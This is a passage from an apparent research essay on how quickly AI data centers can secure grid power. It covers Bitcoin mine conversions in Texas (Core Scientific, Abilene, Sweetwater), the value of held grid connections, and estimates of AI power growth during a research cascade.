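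The delays hurt CoreWeave's stock price. On November 10 its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that the problem was at one data center, but his finance chief corrected him, saying it was with one provider that had several sites. The stock fell 16% the next day. Intrator called the delays a "stumble" that would be cleaned up rapidly, and he was roughly right. By January 2026 CoreWeave had more than 16,000 GPUs running at Denton for OpenAI, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI* (2026). By July the campus had nearly four times as much computing power running as in December.

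Core Scientific found a second customer in July 2026, when AMD, also Riot's tenant at Rockdale, agreed to lease about 530 MW across five sites for 15 years (Core Scientific, 2026). The first power is due at Pecos, Texas, and Auburn, Alabama, in the first half of 2027, and the last by the end of 2028, according to ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026). Core Scientific would then have delivered 530 MW in 29 months, compared with the 469 MW it got running for CoreWeave in the 29 months after the June 2024 contract. The new schedule is more believable than the first one because it is only slightly faster than the pace the company has already achieved.

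Some of this capacity does not come from converted mines. One of the AMD sites is in Hunt County, Texas, where Core Scientific is adding about 430 MW on a new ERCOT connection that won't reach full power until 2029. Buying the Muskogee connection for $1 million per megawatt was a way to avoid a similar wait.

### Why miners convert

AI rent is higher than mining revenue and much steadier. Core Scientific expected about $290 million a year from CoreWeave's first 200 MW, or $1.45 million per megawatt. The 485 MW being billed in late 2026 was worth just over $700 million a year, almost exactly the same rate. AMD's lease works out to about $1.8 million per megawatt a year, although Core Scientific may be paying for more of the construction.

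At the record-low hashprice of early December 2026, a megawatt of mining machines would earn about $0.5 million a year if the machines were new and $0.3 million if they were old. The miner would pay for electricity out of that, while Core Scientific passes the cost of power on to its AI customers. After conversion, each megawatt of grid power yields only about 0.65 MW for AI, which lowers the CoreWeave rent to about $0.9 million a year per megawatt of grid power. That is still two to three times what mining would earn before electricity costs.

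Mining had been becoming less attractive since April 2024, when the Bitcoin software cut the reward for each block from 6.25 to 3.125 bitcoin. This "halving" happens about every four years. Unless the price of bitcoin rises or other miners shut down, it immediately halves a miner's income from new coins while the power bill stays the same. Core Scientific spent 39% of its revenue from mining for itself on power in 2024 and 53% in 2025, and its gross margin on that business fell from 23% to 5%.

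The halving can't be the whole explanation. Its date was predictable, yet Core Scientific announced the expansion of its Denton mine the month it happened, then signed the 200 MW contract seven weeks later. A generous offer from a customer who would also pay for construction probably mattered at least as much. Still, a 12-year lease must look attractive to a miner that can expect three more halvings in that time.

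Mining brought in about four fifths of Core Scientific's revenue in 2025 and less than a tenth in the third quarter of 2026, and the company planned to stop mining altogether by the end of the year. The rest of the industry is also moving from mining to AI. Core Scientific's annual report names Applied Digital, Cipher, Galaxy, Hut 8, IREN and TeraWulf as competitors that have signed AI customers and are converting mines. Some miners have signed contracts that have yet to bring in much revenue. Riot had leased out more than 1.1 GW by November 2026, but most of that capacity had not yet been built.

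### Is a former mine reliable enough?

Fred Thiel, chief executive of the mining company MARA, objected that mines lack the uptime that AI customers need. This is a fair description of mines. A mine that shuts down for two hours every afternoon from June to September is off for 244 hours, so it runs for at most 97.2% of the year, while a data center that promises 99.99% uptime can be off for only 53 minutes a year.

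The objection is much weaker against a converted site, because generators and duplicate supply are among the main additions in a conversion. CoreWeave was paying for 485 MW by November 2026, nearly all of it outside the old Hewlett Packard building. Leases like these often require the tenant to pay whether or not it uses the power, so the payments don't prove uptime. CoreWeave also took up its options before Core Scientific had finished converting a single mine. AMD's lease is better evidence, because AMD could have gone elsewhere and signed when more than 240 MW was already running. MARA itself later turned to AI, which suggests that unreliability isn't a permanent obstacle.

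The tenant still bears some of the risk of losing power. Core Scientific's contracts treat a power cut ordered by a grid operator in an emergency as an event beyond the company's control, and the company warns that its generators may not be enough for a long or very large outage.

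## Abilene and Sweetwater: large Texas sites that went to AI

Lancium planned its campus at Abilene, in West Texas, for bitcoin miners. It was still preparing the land and a substation when AI companies arrived, whereas Core Scientific had to demolish working mines to make room for AI. The Abilene site is now the flagship of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI, Oracle and their partners. The builder, Crusoe, started construction two and a half years after Lancium announced the campus and got power to the first two buildings within a year.

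### What Lancium first planned

Lancium broke ground on its first campus, a 325 MW Bitcoin mine at Fort Stockton, in September 2021 (Lancium, 2021). That December, Taylor County and the city of Abilene approved a second campus on about 800 acres, which would begin at 200 MW and could grow to more than 1 GW. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021) listed the campus's uses as "Bitcoin mining and other energy-intensive applications".

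So it's only roughly right to call Abilene a former mining project, as O'Brien (2026) does in *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn't want*. EnergyTech's *Lancium Breaks Ground on Company's Abilene Clean Campus* reports that Lancium also expected computing service providers as tenants. But miners were the obvious customers. According to a CNBC article carried by NBC DFW, Lancium's president, Ali Fenn, said that in 2018 mining was the only load that suited the company's idea.

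The idea was to put large loads next to wind farms that couldn't sell all their power. Texas had built high-voltage lines to carry wind power from the west of the state to Dallas, Austin and Houston. Michael McNamara, Lancium's chief executive, reasoned that a customer could take power off those lines as easily as a wind farm could put it on, according to S&P Global's *Data center growth in Texas often comes with generation* (2025). In both Abilene and Rockdale, a newcomer used big power lines built for another purpose.

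Lancium chose West Texas partly for its cheap power, but power there may not stay cheap. In a May presentation, Lancium (2025) projected market prices of around $65 per megawatt-hour in West Texas over the next five years, and nearly $80 including delivery. At the hashprice of early December 2026, even a miner with new machines would lose money paying either price, while the difference would matter little to an AI company.

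The original plan was also for the whole campus to adjust its demand on ERCOT's instructions. Lancium's software can turn a customer's demand up or down in as little as five seconds. With an AI tenant, much of that flexibility has to come from other equipment. In a presentation of its 2025 plans, Lancium includes a battery that could supply 1,000 MW for four hours and promises the tenant energy around the clock. It also warns that AI training causes large, sudden swings in demand, which a grid may tolerate at 200 MW but not at 1 GW.

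### Ten months or three and a half years

On July 18, 2024, Crusoe announced that it would build a 200 MW AI data center at Abilene, the first phase of a 1.2 GW project (Crusoe 2024). Crusoe had been a Bitcoin miner, known for running its machines on waste gas from oil wells. It had started construction in June, so the AI deal must have been made a little before the announcement.

Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, described the bidding for the site in an MCJ interview, *Chase Lochmiller, CEO and Co-founder of Crusoe* (2025). The fastest competing offer was 100 MW in two and a half years. When asked whether Crusoe could do it in twelve months, Lochmiller said yes without having done any research. He said Crusoe delivered the first 200 MW in eleven months.

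He has an interest in telling it that way, but independent evidence supports the broad claim. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* says that above-ground construction began in September 2024 and that the first buildings were announced as operational twelve months later, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. The two accounts are consistent if the buildings got power around May 2025 and took about four more months to become fully operational.

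The rest of the campus fell behind schedule. In March 2025, Crusoe expected to finish six more buildings by the middle of 2026, bringing the campus to its full 1.2 GW (Crusoe 2025). A year later, O'Brien reported that the buildings were due by the end of 2026. On April 22, 2026, only about 200 MW of computing was running, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, which relies on a post by Oracle. Lancium had planned to have the 1.2 GW of power online by the end of 2025. If it did, the connection was ready well before most of the buildings.

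Progress was then very fast. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the campus at 824 MW of power for computers and a capital cost of $31.2 billion, based partly on satellite images up to July 27, 2026. The first two buildings provide about 100 MW each, so all eight would provide about 824 MW. In April Epoch AI had expected the last two buildings in November, so the campus probably reached 824 MW between July and November.

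| Counting from | First power, about May 2025 | First buildings operational, September 2025 | 824 MW for computing, July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI project announced, July 2024 | 10 months | 14 months | 24 to 28 months |
| Construction started, June 2024 | 11 months | 15 months | 25 to 29 months |
| County and city approved the campus, December 2021 | 41 months | 45 months | 55 to 59 months |

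The first row applies to an AI company that finds a site like this already available. The last row is closer to the time a site takes from the beginning. It counts from the county's vote, though Lancium may have first requested power somewhat before or after that. The vote is a reasonable starting point because Lancium had picked the land and settled on a number of megawatts by December 2021.

Lancium used the 30 months between the vote and construction to prepare the site. The Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) said in June that the company had been investing in the land and the campus's substation since breaking ground. Before May 2025, Lancium also got full approval for 1,200 MW from ERCOT and from American Electric Power, the local transmission company. Crusoe could not have had grid power in eleven months if all of that work had remained to be done.

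Forty-one months is probably longer than the work requires. Bitcoin's price fell in 2022, and a developer without a rich tenant had little reason to hurry. In June 2024 local officials still described the project as in its early stages. Riot took 24 months from announcement to first power at Corsicana, which also needed a new connection. For a developer starting from nothing in those years, two to three and a half years is a fair estimate.

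Once construction began, Abilene grew faster than any other site covered so far. It added roughly 340 to 400 MW of computing a year, compared with about 160 MW a year at Core Scientific's Denton site.

### The expansion that changed hands

In March 2026, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a plan to add about 600 MW at Abilene. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reports that financing and OpenAI's changing needs had prolonged the talks. OpenAI said it had decided to put the capacity elsewhere.

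Finding a replacement took three weeks. Meta considered leasing the site, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, helped arrange the talks. On March 27, Crusoe (2026) announced a 900 MW campus next door for Microsoft, with two buildings and a power plant. Crusoe expects the first building to have power in mid-2027, about 15 months after the announcement. Together, the two campuses would reach 2.1 GW.

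OpenAI's campus draws mainly on the grid and has about 350 MW of gas generation, which Oracle has described as backup. Microsoft's campus will have a 900 MW power plant, enough for the entire site. Crusoe says the plant will support the grid, but building one that large would be an expensive choice if the grid could easily supply another 900 MW. As at Rockdale, the first customers used existing lines, and further growth needs new infrastructure.

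Lancium described the Texas transmission system as "sold out" in 2025. It said approvals had stagnated over the previous year and new requests exceeded them by more than 1,300%. Lancium had a reason to stress the shortage because it was arguing for new lines that would help its own sites, but the queue has since grown enormously.

### Sweetwater: connected, but mostly empty

IREN, another miner that moved into AI, has a hub in Sweetwater, also in West Texas, that is about as large as the two Abilene campuses together. It consists of Sweetwater 1 (1,400 MW) and Sweetwater 2 (600 MW). IREN connected Sweetwater 1 to the grid around the end of April 2026, according to Converge Digest's *IREN Energizes 1.4GW Texas Data Center Site* (2026). This met IREN's earlier target of April 2026.

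The 1,400 MW Sweetwater site is energized in the sense that its substation has power. In September, IREN (2026) said it was building 300 MW of data center capacity there, about a fifth of the connection's capacity, for delivery in the fourth quarter of 2027. That is 17 to 20 months after the substation got power. Crusoe started construction at Abilene almost a year before power arrived, but at Sweetwater the power came first, so the first AI computing there now depends on when IREN finishes the buildings.

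On September 8, IREN announced that ERCOT had conditionally classified all 2 GW as Base Load in Batch Zero, the joint study of large projects. According to Willkie Farr & Gallagher's *ERCOT Approves Implementing New “Batch Zero Process” for Large Load Interconnections* (2026), a Base Load project needs no further study of its demand, while a project that doesn't qualify for Batch Zero at all can't get approval for its first power and has to wait for a later study.

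A site could qualify if it had received power by July 10, 2026, as Sweetwater 1 apparently had. Sweetwater 2 won't have power until late 2027, so it must have qualified through the progress of its earlier studies.

In March, IREN complained in its *PGRR Comments* (2026) that ERCOT's draft rules set out which projects would count as Base Load but not how to allocate megawatts to them. It was unclear whether a site with approval for 600 MW but equipment for only 100 MW would be allocated 600 MW or 100 MW. In June, ERCOT (2026) said that the capacity allocated to these projects in earlier work would be "effectively preserved". IREN can therefore expect to keep its 2 GW even though other projects have since requested capacity on the same lines.

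But Base Load status does not guarantee 2 GW of running computers, or even 2 GW of electricity at all times. It was still conditional when IREN announced it, and the governor's audit was still unfinished in early December. The status also does not speed up construction or protect a site from a shared operating limit like the one at Corsicana, which ERCOT could also impose in parts of West Texas.

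### Smaller sites, and how much power miners hold

Other miners made similar announcements that week. Soluna announced the status for all 166 MW of its Kati campus, and Hut 8 announced it for a site called Beacon Point. TheEnergyMag's *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) describes this as a new kind of competition. In 2021 miners had boasted about how many machines they had ordered, and in 2024 and 2025 they boasted about their AI contracts.

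Ionic Digital is planning a medium-sized expansion of its campus in Ward County. ERCOT provisionally classified 466 MW there as Base Load, according to TheEnergyMag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*. This is the last part of a 700 MW request, so the site already has about 234 MW. Ionic wants to reach the full amount by the end of 2027.

Announced totals for the industry can mislead because they add up connections at very different stages. In May 2025 Lancium advertised 6.1 GW at five sites. It had approval for 3.2 GW of that and had contracted 1.2 GW to AI data centers, and Crusoe was just getting power to the first 200 MW. IREN is more careful and says it counts a project in its announced portfolio, now more than 5 GW, only after signing a connection agreement. Even then, the project can still be years from running any computers.

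The table sorts the larger Texas sites of six companies by stage. It is only a partial count of what miners hold.

| Site | Energized | Approved, at least provisionally | Planned or under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetwater (IREN) | 1,400 MW | 600 MW | |
| Corsicana (Riot) | 1,000 MW | | |
| Rockdale (Riot) | 700 MW | | |
| Rockdale (Bitdeer) | 563 MW | | 179 MW |
| Denton (Core Scientific) | 394 MW | | |
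| Hunt County (Core Scientific) | | | 430 MW |
| Ward County (Ionic Digital) | 234 MW | 466 MW | |
| Helios (Galaxy) | 200 MW | 1,430 MW | |
| Total | 4,491 MW | 2,496 MW | 609 MW |

The first total would be about 3.9 GW if only the original 400 MW at Corsicana is live. The approved power at Helios includes 830 MW that ERCOT approved in January 2026.

These companies have nearly twice as much energized power as approved power still waiting to be energized, whereas nearly everything in the whole Texas queue is only a request. Their energized total is about 11% of the 41 GW that miners had requested by 2023, compared with the 7% that was operating as mines in early 2024. The comparison is rough because the Rockdale mines are older than ERCOT's process for large customers, but it supports the idea that counting only mines understates the completion rate.

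More than half of the energized power is at Sweetwater and Corsicana, and neither site is expected to deliver any AI capacity before September 2027. Miners do have connected power, but it runs to old Bitcoin mines and empty land that an AI company could not use right away.

### What a held connection is worth

A grid connection agreement works like a financial option, because the holder pays a little now for the right to use a lot of power later and can give up that right if no tenant appears. For Sweetwater 2, IREN committed only $4.1 million in nonrefundable costs and $26.9 million in refundable deposits, according to TipRanks' *IREN signs 600MW grid connection agreement for Sweetwater 2*.

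Core Scientific paid about $1 million per megawatt for connected power at Muskogee. If Sweetwater 2 eventually sold at that price, the connection would be worth $600 million. Ignoring land, IREN's own substation and the interest lost on the deposits, the nonrefundable payment is worth making if the chance of success is above

4.1 ÷ 600 = 0.7%.

The real threshold is higher because those other costs aren't trivial, and a connection due in late 2027 is worth less than one available today. But even at ten times that threshold, it would still make financial sense for a developer to request power at sites that will probably never need it. Texas regulators proposed and then dropped a nonrefundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt, which would have added $30 million for a project this size and raised the threshold to almost 6%.

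The option is worth more because its holder can change tenants. Riot stopped expanding its mine at Corsicana and later found an AI lab that would pay about $1.8 billion a year. Lancium's whole business is building power connections and charging tenants for each megawatt they reserve, whether or not they use it. In August 2026 Nvidia was reportedly going to invest $2 billion in the company (Hess 2026, *Nvidia invests up to US$3B in Lancium*). A chipmaker has good reason to do this if its customers can't get the power to run the chips they want to buy.

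Buyers seem to pay a high price for connected power mostly to avoid waiting. Lancium hired the Brattle Group, a consultancy, and the engineering firm Electric Power Engineers to study a network of very high-voltage lines in the Texas Panhandle that could serve 24 GW of new load. The estimated cost was $8.7 billion, or about $360,000 per megawatt. That covers only the lines, substations and related upgrades, not the full cost of supplying a customer. Still, Core Scientific paid nearly three times as much per megawatt for a connection it could use without waiting for such lines.

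### Do held connections crowd out other users?

At Sweetwater 1, IREN is building data centers for 300 MW and holding another 1,100 MW. Because ERCOT treats Base Load as committed, engineers must leave room for all of it when they study other projects nearby. A factory that could use 200 MW next year might have to wait for a new line while existing capacity goes unused. IREN did nothing wrong by requesting the power first, but that doesn't show it will make the best use of it.

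Other customers' bills can also rise if utilities build lines for customers who never come. Brattle's preliminary figures for the Panhandle show that the full 24 GW would lower the transmission rate for other customers by about $2.20 per kilowatt a year, but if only 12 GW arrived, the same lines would raise it by about $2.50. Argus Media's *Stargate stall shows ERCOT's planning problem* (2026) uses OpenAI's canceled expansion as an example of how uncertain forecasts of electricity demand are.

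Abilene is also the best reply to the objection. If Lancium hadn't secured power before it had an AI tenant, Crusoe would have had to wait for power in 2024. Microsoft soon took over the expansion that OpenAI dropped. Large sites take years to develop, so developers have to start before they know who the customer will be, and some of their projects will look like hoarding for a while.

That reply is convincing if the developer is building or will sell to someone who will, but much less so if the developer is waiting indefinitely for a better price. The longer deadlines that Texas regulators adopted in September 2026 make waiting easier. The crowding also affects some companies more than others. An AI company can probably rent the unused part of Sweetwater, since it would pay far more than IREN could earn from mining there. A factory that can't match that rent has to wait for ERCOT to study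 its own request.

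## What mining's pace implies for an AI research cascade

In the cases covered so far, customers waited between five months and three and a half years for first power. Nearly all those with short waits used lines or power plants built for another purpose.

| Case | Size | Months to first power | What it inherited | What limited growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mining, 2021 | About 2.8 GW added in a year | Varied by site | Underused plants and old industrial sites | Ready sites, then low profits |
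| Kazakhstan, 2021 | About 1 GW added in a year | Varied by site | Spare capacity on a Soviet-era grid | Too few working plants at the winter peak |
| Rockdale (Whinstone) | 700 MW | 5 to 8, from the lease | A smelter's transmission lines | Buildings, then probably the grid |
| Rockdale (Bitmain) | 563 MW | 10 to 22, from the start of construction | The same lines | The price of bitcoin |
| Corsicana | 400 MW at first, 1 GW approved | 24, from the announcement | No old connection, but spare capacity nearby | Riot's switch to AI |
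| Denton | 262 MW for AI computers | 7, from the start of conversion | A working mine's connection | Construction and equipment |
| Abilene | 824 MW for AI computers | 11 from the start of construction, 41 from local approval | Lines built for wind farms | Transmission |
| British Columbia | 1,403 MW requested | Never connected | A public utility's surplus | A cabinet order |

The waits aren't directly comparable, because companies measure them from different starting points. Denton already had power, so its seven months are the time it took to get the first AI computers running. The list also overrepresents successes, because developers who asked for a gigawatt and gave up rarely published how long they had waited.

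Abilene is the clearest case of a site outgrowing the grid power it inherited. Oracle's Larry Ellison said it could expand to as many as 20 buildings, but people involved told The Information that the grid could supply only eight without new lines, which would take several years to build.

### How AI differs from mining as a customer

AI is a much larger load. American mines were drawing about 8 GW at the end of 2025, when AI data centers worldwide had 29.6 GW of power capacity, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). Epoch AI gets almost the same figure by adding up the rated power of all the AI chips sold and multiplying by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. Data centers would draw that much only if every chip ran at full power. Epoch AI reports that large AI sites typically average 60% to 80% of capacity, so actual use was probably between 18 and 24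 GW.

AI sites are also larger. Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 1,037 MW of capacity for computers alone in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Microsoft plans 2,263 MW at one site in Wisconsin by 2028. An old smelter's grid connection that was large enough for a mine would supply only part of the power for a campus of that size.

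AI companies can also pay far more for electricity than miners can. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI's data center capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW during 2025, and the company reportedly spent $16 billion on computing that year. If its capacity averaged 1.25 GW, OpenAI spent about $1,460 for every megawatt-hour its sites could have used. In December 2025, a new mining machine earned about $117 per megawatt-hour. Most of OpenAI's spending went on chips and buildings, so it couldn't have paid close to $1,460 for electricity alone. But if power costs $60 per megawatt-hour, tripling the price would add only 8% to OpenAI's computing costs, while it would put most miners out of business.

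Mines are quicker to build than AI data centers. The largest AI data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which is very fast for such buildings but slower than Whinstone's first sheds. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for an ordinary large data center and two to three for a very large one or a power plant. An AI company can wait for power while it builds, so an 18-month wait may not delay it at all, though it would have ruined Whinstone's plans.

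Political support is harder to compare, because AI has support from national governments that mining never had, and Quebec openly prefers AI to mining, but local opposition is growing with the industry. Communities delayed 4 GW of data center projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to McKinsey's *Powering AI*. That is more than American miners added in all of 2021. Latitude Media's *As ChatGPT turns three, something is amiss at the AI-energy nexus* cites a count of at least 16 projects, worth $64 billion, that local officials had delayed or blocked. It lists Georgia, Illinois, Tennessee, Missouri and Idaho among the states where officials were turning to moratoriums. Texas, which welcomed miners, has paused its largest data center connections.

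### Can AI data centers switch off?

CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* explains that data center owners try to run around the clock at close to full capacity because their equipment is so expensive. An hour without power costs an AI company more than ten times what it costs a miner. An AI company can still come out ahead by agreeing to occasional power cuts if that gets it connected sooner. Cutting a site's annual energy use by 0.25% loses the equivalent of 22 hours of operation a year, while connecting a year earlier gains 8,760 hours. At that rate, the cuts would take about 400 years to cancel out the gain.

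Trials suggest that modest power cuts are practical. In 2025 the startup Emerald AI, working with Oracle and Nvidia, reduced the power use of a 256-chip cluster in Phoenix by 25% for three hours while it kept running AI jobs. The software slowed or paused work that could wait and left urgent jobs alone. The trial was small, since a cluster that size draws a few hundred kilowatts. The 2026 experiments in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* went further by raising and lowering power during production work. S&P Global reports that Nvidia's DSX Flex, a design for adjustable data centers, has also cut power use by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work.

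A 25% cut is much smaller than the 95% cut Riot made in August 2023. To match Riot's 430 MW reduction, an AI operator cutting by a quarter would need 1,720 MW of data centers. It could cut its grid use further by running on batteries or generators, or by moving work elsewhere. The US energy secretary's advisory board found that companies can route some inference (running finished models for users) to regions where the grid is less strained, according to eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid*. The board still thought the country needed more firm power.

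*Rethinking Load Growth*, a 2025 study by Norris, Profeta and colleagues, estimated how much new load brief cuts would make room for in the 22 largest American balancing authorities, the organizations that match supply to demand in each region. Suppose a region is prepared to serve 100 GW, and demand passes 95 GW only on a few hot afternoons. A new 5 GW load could run at full power except on those afternoons, when it would have to give up whatever took the total above 100 GW. The study calculated how much constant load each region could add before the new customers lost a given share of their annual energy.

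Enlit World's *Significant flexible load potential for US grid finds Duke study* reports that with a loss of 0.25%, the US grid could take the 76 GW that Ostrovsky mentions, or 10% of the country's peak demand. At 0.5%, the mid-Atlantic grid PJM could take 18 GW, the Midwestern grid MISO 15 GW and Texas 10 GW, according to Utility Dive. At their 2021 pace, American miners would have needed 27 years to add 76 GW.

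Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* describes the result, in what it calls overly simplified terms, as room for 76 GW of new AI data centers today with no new power generation. The simplification matters because a region can have plenty of spare generation but no spare transmission capacity to the place where someone wants to build. The Nicholas Institute at Duke University, which published the study, calls it a first-order estimate. Each new site would still need a substation, and often more. The study also doesn't address what happens if many sites disconnect together after a fault, which is the constraint on Corsicana's group. The 10 GW for Texas is also small compared with the 65 GW of projects that ERCOT had found eligible as base load by August.

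Norris and colleagues give good evidence that generation need not delay the next few tens of gigawatts of new load, provided the new customers cut their demand. They say little about how many of those gigawatts utilities could connect in a year.

### An estimate of growth during a cascade

Mining's pace can be turned into a rough estimate. Let *P* be the power capacity of AI data centers when a cascade begins, *r* the new power that comes online each year, *T* the length of the cascade in years, and *S* the power that AI companies take over from miners. AI's power then grows by the proportion

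(*rT* + *S*) ÷ *P*.

Start with *P* = 29.6 GW, the Stanford figure for the end of 2025, and *r* = 2.8 GW, the central estimate for American mining in 2021. Let the cascade last one year. For *S*, use 11 GW, which is the 10.3 GW of American mines whose size EIA knew, rounded up to allow for some of the 36 it couldn't size. Then

(2.8 × 1 + 11) ÷ 29.6 = 47%.

Building at mining's pace accounts for only about 9 of the 47 points. The rest depends on AI companies taking over every Bitcoin mine in the country within a year, which they couldn't do.

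Converting mines to AI computing is too slow. Fourteen months after work began at Denton, Core Scientific had 67 MW of AI computing ready out of an eventual 262 MW, or about a quarter. The sites that Core Scientific and Riot have already leased to AI companies also probably account for 2 to 3 GW of the 11 GW of grid power, which leaves about 8 GW. If every remaining mine were converted as fast as Denton, AI companies would gain about 2 GW in the first year. Even that assumes there are enough electricians and switchgear for dozens of conversions at once.

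An American AI company might not use all the power that goes to Bitcoin mines abroad. Mining used about 22 GW worldwide in December 2025, well over half of it outside the United States. But some of those foreign mines are in countries like Ethiopia and Kazakhstan, where the company might not want to put its most valuable chips, or might not be allowed to send them.

*P* has also grown. AI computing capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year, according to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI estimates that chips get about 40% more efficient each year, so the power they need would have risen by a factor of about 1.9, to 55 GW. Counting sites gives a lower number. In late November, Epoch AI's database covered 96 AI data centers with a total power capacity of 19.6 GW. In September, the 86 sites it then covered held about 44% of the world's AI computing. If the 96 sites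 have 44% of the power, the world total is about 45 GW. The site count should be lower, because some chips that makers have sold aren't running yet. 50 GW is a reasonable compromise.

The next table uses mining's pace throughout and the most that conversion at Denton's speed could add.

| Length of cascade | New power at mining's pace | Converted mines, at most | Growth from 29.6 GW | Growth from 50 GW |
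|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 GW | 0.2 GW | 5% | 3% |
| 1 year | 2.8 GW | 2 GW | 16% | 10% |
| 2 years | 5.6 GW | 8 GW | 46% | 27% |
| 5 years | 14 GW | 8 GW | 74% | 44% |

The original 47% figure was therefore about right for a two-year cascade that began at the end of 2025, but far too high for a one-year cascade beginning now. If AI companies could connect power only as fast as miners did, a short cascade would have to run on roughly the amount of electricity available at its start.

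The choice of *P* matters because *r* is a US figure and *P* is a global one. Epoch AI assumed in its 2025 projections that half of AI capacity was in the United States. On that assumption, the US equivalent of *P* is 25 GW instead of 50, and using it would double each percentage in the last column.

OpenAI had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and Anthropic had 1.4 GW according to an internal OpenAI memo. One year of mining's growth, 2.8 GW, would have more than doubled either company's capacity if that company had received all of it. Outside forecasts give each company 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, when another 2.8 GW would add about half.

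### AI's own growth is better evidence

AI's value of *r* can be estimated from the power AI companies have added, rather than guessed from mining. The world's stock of AI computing tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because efficiency rose 40%, its power capacity only roughly doubled, from about 14 GW to 29.6 GW. That increase was about 16 GW in one year, with about 8 GW in the United States if half the capacity is there.

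Other figures for the United States are in the same range:

- 451 Research, a market research firm, forecast that the grid power supplied to American data centers would rise by 11.3 GW in 2025, according to MishTalk's *How Much Additional Power Will Data Centers Need by 2035?*. This includes ordinary data centers and mines.
- BloombergNEF counted more than 23 GW of data center capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States, as reported by Arnold (2026), in *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed*. If those projects take two years on average, American builders finish about 9 GW a year.

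None of the three figures isolates AI load newly connected to the American grid. The chip figures include chips waiting for installation, and the other two include non-AI data centers. Grid figures also omit sites that run on their own turbines, so they understate the load. Still, 8 to 11 GW a year is three to four times the 2.8 GW that miners added, and errors of this kind seem unlikely to account for the difference.

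The pace was higher in 2026, when AI's power worldwide rose by 15 to 25 GW, from 29.6 GW to between 45 and 55 GW. At 20 GW a year from a base of 50 GW, it would grow 40% in a one-year cascade and 80% in a two-year one. AI's additions already include converted mines, so *S* drops out of the formula.

These numbers assume a constant pace, but the pace has been rising. Quarterly additions of AI computing have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. A cascade could do little to speed this up at first, because a data center that opens in the next 12 months is almost certainly under construction already. Once a building has its roof, Epoch AI by default allows another 150 days to fit it out, install racks and connect the network. Most of the new power in a one-year cascade would therefore come from projects that companies chose to build before anyone knew a cascade was coming.

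### What the argument over power looks like

CSIS calls electricity supply "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. *Maximizing American Gross Domestic Intelligence with Hybrid Inference* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, expresses the same view with a formula in which a country's AI output depends on the smaller of the power it has available and the power its chips could use. China has spare power but too few advanced chips, while the United States, on this account, has more chips than it can power.

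NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* (2026) reports that nearly half of the 12 GW of data center capacity planned for 2026 was facing delays or cancellations, and that the wait for transformers had grown from 24–30 months before the AI boom to four or five years. An OpenAI manager told The Information that the company had almost considered assembling its own transformers, much as Chad Harris had assembled his own substation at Rockdale.

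Even so, if half of the 12 GW arrived on time, that 6 GW would be more than twice what mining added in its best year. The transformer figures don't apply to every developer either, since companies keep opening large data centers within two years of breaking ground. Some ordered early, and others bought sites that already had the equipment. A developer starting from nothing today might well wait four years, too long to contribute to a short cascade.

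Epoch AI is the main source of the opposing view, though one of its earlier reports, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, named power as the constraint likely to bind first. By December 2025, it had published a newsletter arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ostrovsky, writing for Epoch AI in July 2026, thinks American supply will "probably" keep up with demand. He points out that inflation-adjusted electricity prices have stayed roughly flat since the early 2000s, so American generation may have stopped growing because nobody needed more of it. On current trends, American AI data centers could need 100 GW by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 GW for all of American industry in 2025. The country last added demand like that in the 1980s.

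These positions conflict less than they seem to, because power can be the tightest constraint on where and when a company builds even while total capacity doubles every year. CSIS is concerned with that constraint, but a cascade depends more on how fast total capacity grows.

The mining record suggests that prices can help show whether sites or chips are scarcer. In the summer of 2021, when sites were scarce, mining machines got cheap and hosting got expensive. If American AI were short mainly of power, one would expect a similar pattern, but so far it hasn't appeared. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, and the price of renting one rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. During 2025, CoreWeave cut the time between receiving hardware and earning revenue on it from about three months to weeks.

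This test isn't conclusive. China's ban took miners by surprise, but AI companies can see a shortage of sites coming and order fewer chips. A scarcity of powered buildings could also explain the rising rents. Still, a severe power shortage should have left some large buyer wanting to sell chips it couldn't plug in.

### Is mining a useful precedent?

Hardly anyone seems to have used mining as a precedent for how fast AI could get power, and it is mostly absent from the argument about research cascades. Market forecasts like 451 Research's count mines as another kind of data center. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* finds no precedent in the history of utilities for growth of this size and speed, but argues that the country is technically capable of supplying the power and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory.

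An optimist would say that mining shows how fast utilities can connect an undemanding customer. Miners accepted remote sites, bare warehouses, no backup power and occasional shutdowns, and some got hundreds of megawatts within a year or two, despite having little money and few allies. On this view, a richer industry that accepted the same conditions could surely do better.

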